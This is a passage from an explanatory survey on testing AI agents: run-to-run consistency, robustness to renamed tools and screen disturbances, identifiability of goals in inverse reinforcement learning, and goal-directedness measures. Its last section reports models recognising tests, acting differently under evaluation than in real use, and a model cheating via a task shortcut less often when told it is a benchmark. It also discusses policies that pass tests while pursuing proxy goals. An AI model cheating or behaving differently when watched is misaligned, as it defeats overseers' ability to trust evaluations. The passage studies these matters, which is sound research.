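| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 |

In 68 of the 180 recorded passes, the agent did not pass the same task in every run. Fable 5.1 passed six more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol in the recorded run, but four fewer when counting only tasks passed in every run. With 66 tasks, neither difference is large enough to rank the two models with confidence. The submissions also used different software around the models, which may explain some of the variation.

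Five runs are still few, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, by the Wilson interval. Sediqin and colleagues found that such a check can be unstable when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. In one round of five runs per task, its result changed between runs on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second round, on 50 of those tasks drawn at random, it changed on 46%.

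Agents can remain unreliable even without random sampling. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three smaller models always choose the most probable next piece of text. Two became more reliable and the third became less so. For all three, the share of tasks solved in every run was still lower than the average success rate.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of the inconsistency. One OSWorld task is to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, a reasonable interpretation, but the grading program checks the setting for all future documents. The group rewrote the instructions to state what the grading programs require. GPT-5 then solved 58% of tasks in all three runs, up from 45%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 67%, up from 61%. As with the useless key, a tester should check how an agent could have read its instruction before attributing the wrong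 goal to it.

Agents tend to succeed more often when they follow a stable procedure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Where a model tended to use the same tools in the same order, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% where the order varied more. Easy tasks may produce both stable procedures and correct results, so this doesn't show that forcing an agent to repeat its steps would help. But a user can check whether the steps vary without knowing the right answer.

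### Renamed tools and false descriptions

Cosmetic changes to the screen can reduce reliability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran each task three times, two of them on desktops that looked different but worked the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55.7% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 61.2% when the screen stayed the same. GPT-5's drop, from 45.4% to 41.6%, was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's result hardly changed.

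Agents that work through software tools receive a list of the tools' names and descriptions instead of a screen. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) changed naming conventions and data formats in a web research test and a customer-service test, which they ran on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On their public tracker, 13 of the 15 models kept at least 90% of their original success rate after these changes. Only 6 did so when the researchers reworded the user's request without changing its meaning.

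In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when they tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work) and Toolathlon (software tools). They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tools by removing information, adding irrelevant material or inserting errors. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest original score, fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

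The results are compatible because the studies made different kinds of changes. Rabanser and colleagues changed the form of the interface but kept its content accurate, much like rotating a grid. Xu and colleagues often removed something the agent needed or gave it false information, which makes the task harder even for an ideal agent. Among their changes to tools, rewriting a description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A call to a misdescribed tool still runs, with no error message to alert the agent to the problem.

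*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaced the names of actions, first with synonyms and then with meaningless labels such as "z1". Any use of an old name returned an error. An agent that fails with synonyms may only have memorised the original names. If it fails only with the meaningless labels, it may depend on what the names mean.

### Pop-ups, moved buttons and other people's data

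*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that click and type under 42 kinds of disturbance on web pages and phones, including pop-ups, delays, incoming calls and fake search bars. Each agent had three attempts at a task, which counted as solved if at least one succeeded. Even by this lenient measure, all seven agents did worse, with relative drops of 14% to 79%. Timing disturbances reduced success by 35% and purely visual ones by 16%.

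Two of the phone agents used the same model, GPT-5.5, and both solved 40% of the undisturbed tasks. With disturbances, one solved 25.7% and the other 8.6%. Their software differed in how it read the screen, tracked progress and carried out actions, so the score depends on both the model and the software. The ten-step limit may also have contributed to the drops, since an agent that closes a pop-up has one fewer step for its task.

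An agent's actions after a change can help explain why it failed. *StressWeb* (2026) reports that web agents repeated exactly the same action at least once in 58% of runs on normal pages and in 96% when the page's controls were remapped. An agent that keeps pressing a button that does nothing has probably failed to adapt, which suggests a capability failure rather than a proxy goal.

An agent may do better on a changed layout than on the original. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes pages redesigned to make the state of their controls easier for a model to see. On these pages, success rose from 13% to 31% for Qwen3-VL and from 12% to 32% for OpenCUA. A tester who had started with the redesigned pages and switched to the ordinary ones would have reported that the same two models severely lacked robustness.

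Real apps also differ from one user to the next. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled the same phone apps with content for different invented users and gave agents the same kinds of task for each. Six open models completed 48% to 54% of individual tasks, but they completed only 17% to 26% of task types for every user. When the models failed on a screen with personal content, they often chose the wrong item.

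Part of the difference between those two ranges comes from chance rather than the users' content. An agent that succeeds half the time for each user will usually fail for at least one of them, just as it would usually fail at least once if it repeated the task for one user. Running the agent on one user's phone as many times as there are users would show how much failure to expect when the content stays the same.

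A model's average success rate can also rise while the share of task types that work for every user falls. Park and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on examples of successful behaviour, which raised its average from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered the share of task types that worked for every user from 22.5% to 20.0%. Further training, which rewarded the model for completing the steps that depend on a user's own content, raised the two figures to 64.5% and 27.5%.

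## What behaviour can prove about a goal

When a mouse runs past the cheese in maze after maze and stops in the upper right corner, it is natural to infer from its recorded moves that it wants to be there. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* study when such inferences are justified. Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards, while the inverse problem is to find which reward functions would make a given policy optimal.

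An agent's behaviour is usually consistent with infinitely many reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes. *Representational unidentifiability* occurs when reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so no test can tell them apart. *Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments the tester has tried but would lead to different behaviour in others. Testing the agent in the right new environment can remove this second kind.

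### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Suppose four squares are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an agent. Subtracting 1 from each value and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent with these values acts exactly as before. In general, multiplying every reward by a positive number $\alpha$ and adding a constant $c$ changes a policy's return in an endless task from $G$ to

$$G' = \alpha G + \frac{c}{1-\gamma},$$

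so the policy with the highest $G$ also has the highest $G'$. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. The constant does matter in a task that the agent can end. A mouse that earns a bonus on every step until it touches the cheese has a reason to put off touching it.

No experiment can rule out that an agent's reward is zero everywhere, because every policy would then be optimal, including always walking to the cheese. Amin and Singh set this case aside and only require a method to identify a goal when the agent has one.

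They attach rewards to squares. If rewards can also depend on moves, there is a less obvious way to change them without changing behaviour, called *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it leaves the optimal policies as they were. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and every move earns the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward. In the notation of *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

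$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

What the agent gains by entering a state it loses again on leaving, once discounting is taken into account. Over $T$ steps, everything cancels except at the two ends:

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't choose where it starts, and in an endless task the middle term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return from any given start therefore shifts by the same amount.

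In an invented maze, a mouse can reach the cheese in two steps, either by crossing a bell or by going around it. Touching the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The bell's square has a potential of 1 and all other squares have 0. Stepping onto the bell then adds 0.9 to the reward, each further step spent on it subtracts 0.1, and stepping off it subtracts 1.

| What the mouse does | Rewards for cheese only | Return | Rewards after shaping | Return |
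|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes over the bell to the cheese | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9 |
| Goes past the bell to the cheese | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0.9 |
| Steps on the bell and stays there for ever | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, … | 0 |

An optimal mouse would never take an extra step to ring the bell, though the shaped reward function might seem to train it to do so. Moving the walls doesn't help the tester, because the sums cancel in every layout. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem, which also says that potential shaping is the only such addition, apart from rescaling, that is certain to preserve the optimal policies in every environment. A time limit can break the equivalence, though. If the episode always ends after one step, the mouse gets 0.9 for stepping on the bell and never receives the penalty for stepping off.

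*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains ambiguous about a reward function given several kinds of evidence, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. The ambiguity depends on the kind of evidence, and even unlimited data often fits more than one reward function.

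### Three goals in one maze

Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that a tester can address. Suppose a mouse's goal could be the cheese, the upper right corner or the nearest yellow object. The cheese is yellow, and the mouse takes the shortest path to its goal. The table gives its destination under each candidate goal.

| Layout | Wants cheese | Wants the corner | Wants anything yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
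| Cheese in the corner | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Cheese in the lower left | Cheese | Corner | Cheese |
| Cheese in the corner, yellow ball near the start | Corner | Corner | Ball |
| Cheese in the lower left, yellow ball near the start | Cheese | Corner | Ball |

A run with only the cheese, placed in the corner, rules out none of the candidate goals. Moving the cheese to the lower left rules out the corner if the mouse goes to the cheese, and rules out the other two candidates if it goes to the corner. With the cheese moved and the ball added, a single run leaves only one candidate.

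Which goals a test can rule out depends on the family of levels it uses. If the real goal is the cheese and the generator varies the walls, the starting point and the position of the cheese, a mouse that seeks anything yellow would still pass every level. If the generator adds yellow balls but leaves the cheese in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner would pass instead. Adding the balls and moving the cheese rules out both alternatives, but the tester chose which alternatives to consider. A mouse that seeks the smallest object in the maze would also pass if the cheese is always smaller than the ball.

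A goal can also be a mixture. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, the corner is worth $w$, and reaching either one ends the episode. If the cheese is $k$ steps further away than the corner, the mouse chooses the cheese only if

$$\gamma^k > w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mouse that walks 5 extra steps to the cheese must value the corner at less than 0.59. After 10 extra steps the limit is 0.35, and after 20 it is 0.12. A small maze doesn't have room for enough extra steps to rule out a weak interest in the corner. Amin and Singh describe a similar agent, which goes to the same square, $x$, from everywhere in its maze. Redrawing the walls reveals that it also values another square, $y$, which it prefers when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4.

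### How far a free experimenter can get

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control of the environment can recover the reward of every square to any accuracy, apart from its scale and zero point. The experimenter first pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay in its square for ever or jump to the partner square, so its choice shows which of the two it values more. Each round halves the candidates for the best square, and the same procedure finds the worst.

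The experimenter then offers a gamble in every remaining square. The agent can stay or accept a jump that leads to the worst square with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which gives the square's value on a scale from worst to best. Because one environment can offer a different gamble in every square, a grid of 100 squares needs about 7 environments to find the best square, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to place the others to within 1%.

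Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls, since nobody can build a maze in which a mouse jumps from one corner to another. Their method chooses each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. In a simulation, one square of a 10 × 10 grid was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter saw the agent's behaviour in only one maze, even the best of many estimates of these values had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5.

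The positive result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its reward function stays the same from one environment to the next. It also assumes that the experimenter can design the environments freely and see what the agent would do in every square, not just along one path. Arghal and colleagues consider such conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

Trained maze agents don't meet the theorem's conditions either. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied took wrong turns, and whether it pursued the cheese depended on how far away the cheese was. The theorem also assumes that competence and goal carry over to new levels, which is what a generalisation test is meant to find out.

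### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's errors and biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work back to both parts. Even an observer who knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly can't do so, because any reward function fits any policy when combined with a suitable planner. A mouse that always runs to the corner could:

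- want the corner and plan well;
- want the cheese but make systematic errors that take it to the corner;
- want to avoid the corner and always choose the worst move for that purpose;
- want nothing and follow a fixed rule.

The last three look contrived, so an observer might prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any pair that produces $\pi$ is nearly a program for $\pi$ itself, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But "wants nothing and always does $\pi$" takes hardly any more code than $\pi$, and so is always among the simplest explanations. The opposite goal is also nearly free. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as a cost, then

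$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so two minus signs turn a mouse that wants the corner into one that hates it and plans perversely.

This argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and in a language invented for the purpose the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. They were also thinking of people, whose biases take a lot of code to describe. For a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner, "wants the corner and plans well" is very short, so simplicity doesn't count against that explanation, but it doesn't exclude the one with two minus signs either.

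They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the goal or the planner that observation can't supply. Testers routinely do this. Brown and Young, for example, assume in their scoring that an agent usually picks the object it values more. Shah and colleagues attribute a wrong goal to a policy only if it is capable of achieving the intended one. Such assumptions are reasonable for an agent that skilfully avoids obstacles, but they are part of the evidence for its goal.

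All the explanations of the corner-running mouse predict the same moves, so the choice between them matters only when someone uses the inferred goal for something other than predicting those moves. If a programmer corrected the mouse's planning errors without changing its goal, the mouse would eat the cheese under one explanation but still run to the corner under another.

### Known goal, unknown beliefs

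Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices, because those choices also depend on what the agent expects each action to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much the observer can still predict. They assume that the agent maximises a known quantity according to its own model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.

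The paper's running example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 60% of patients recover with treatment 1 and 40% with treatment 0. Two in five patients have a certain blood-pressure status, $Z=1$, and doctors now want to use the system on people taking a second drug that gives everyone this status. Two causal models fit the training data perfectly. Under the first, 80% of the new patients would recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0, while under the second, 40% would recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

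Let $\Delta$ be the advantage in recovery rate that the system expects from treatment 1 once everyone has the status $Z=1$. The training data restrict it to

$$-0.4 \le \Delta \le 0.8.$$

In this example the width of the range is $2(1-P(Z=1))$, where $P(Z=1)$ is the share of training patients who already had that status. If the share had been 90%, the width would be only 0.2, which is often narrow enough to settle the choice. As the share falls to zero, the range widens to the full interval from −1 to 1. CoinRun training levels with the coin always at the end correspond to a share of zero, since they contain no evidence about a coin anywhere else.

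Bellot and colleagues also prove that correct predictions in several environments narrow the range. The observer can rule out nothing if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, or if it pursues a proxy goal whose relation to the observed one is completely unknown. A partial link between the two goals helps a little. For example, if at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure have also recovered by the system's own measure, the lower limit for $\Delta$ is −0.64 instead of −0.4.

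The bounds show which choices the observer can't rule out, not how often an agent will make the wrong one. They also assume a much more orderly agent than most of those in the maze experiments. Allowing for slightly wrong predictions widens the range. With errors of up to 0.1 in the system's probabilities, the lower limit in the medical example drops to about −0.55.

### Ambiguity in the training levels

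Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the corresponding problem for training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies on every distribution of levels used in training. CoinRun with the coin at the end is nearly ambiguous between "get the coin" and "reach the end".

Such a training environment can provably produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. An agent could play perfectly for the intended goal on the training distributions and perfectly for the wrong goal everywhere else. Because this agent is optimal in training, a procedure that accepts any optimal agent could return it.

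Their main concern is AI systems that answer questions. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a system learns to predict the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training labels do contain mistakes, and the mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every optimal system predicts what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct.

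The "may" in the theorem does not specify a probability. The theorem assumes a procedure that does not favour any optimal agent over another, but real training favours some rules, such as running right in CoinRun.

Removing the ambiguity between two goals from training does not always ensure that an agent learns the intended one. Moving the cheese away from the corner in a small share of training levels makes seeking the cheese and seeking the corner different goals under the formal definition. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice could still learn to seek the corner, because training never reaches exact optimality.

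### Is prediction enough?

One reply is that none of this matters, because a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour. It draws on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which also underlies the agents-and-devices definition. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has a goal. On this view, the mouse that wants the corner and the one that perversely hates it are the same mouse described in two ways, and the observer should use whichever description better predicts its behaviour.

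In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how strongly a policy's behaviour is directed at a goal, taking one goal at a time. They consider agents that pursue the goal with every possible degree of competence, find the one that best predicts the tested policy's choices, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guesses.

Suppose a mouse at a fork takes the branch with the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, and its advantage over a coin toss is

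$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that ignores the cheese and chooses at random scores zero, and one that always takes the cheese scores 0.69.

Treating the goal as a summary of behaviour is enough for predicting what the agent will do in levels like those already observed. But if the cheese was always in the right-hand branch, "wants the cheese" and "prefers to go right" both score 0.19, and they make opposite predictions for the first maze with cheese on the left. A tester who cares only about prediction still has to choose between them, and that requires a level where their predictions differ, because the old data fits both equally well.

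The tester should report a prediction about behaviour, such as "the agent takes the cheese in mazes of this kind, wherever the cheese is". Others can check this prediction, and it doesn't depend on what goals really are. Brown and Young similarly pose goal generalisation as the problem of predicting an agent's choices from its training.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internal activity. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. If they are right, a score of 0.19 doesn't measure a property the mouse has independently of an observer, but whether the mouse will turn left for the cheese is still a factual question.

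Attributing an agent's behaviour to planning errors rather than a hidden preference can also lead to different predictions about what it will do after retraining. Probes may help distinguish the two explanations, provided that the policy uses the information they detect.

### Whether the policy can recognise a test

No perturbation changes the fact that a test level is part of a test. A policy that pursues the intended goal in tests and a proxy goal in real use would pass every test. It could do this without a concept of testing. If yellow balls appear only in test mazes, for example, a mouse could learn to behave differently whenever it sees one.

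Language models can often recognise tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, chosen separately for that model, about where the transcript came from. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half, ranged from 0.76 for the weakest models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

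Some of the judges' accuracy may come from the mix of transcripts. Agents at work appeared in 24% of the test transcripts but 44% of the real ones, so recognising the type of task would help a little. Every judge also found real transcripts from Claude models less test-like than those from other models. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tasks were long, and in each the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the tests, so recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

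That comparison alone can't identify the cause, because tests and real tasks may differ in many ways. Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

A newer model may change its behaviour in response to a smaller cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative study from November 2026, the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

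The sentence mentions both a benchmark and what it measures, so the model may have reacted to the objective rather than to being tested, as Hsu and Arnesen's models did. A version that mentions only the benchmark would help separate the two explanations. Neither version would show how often the model cheats in real use, because all the runs were tests.
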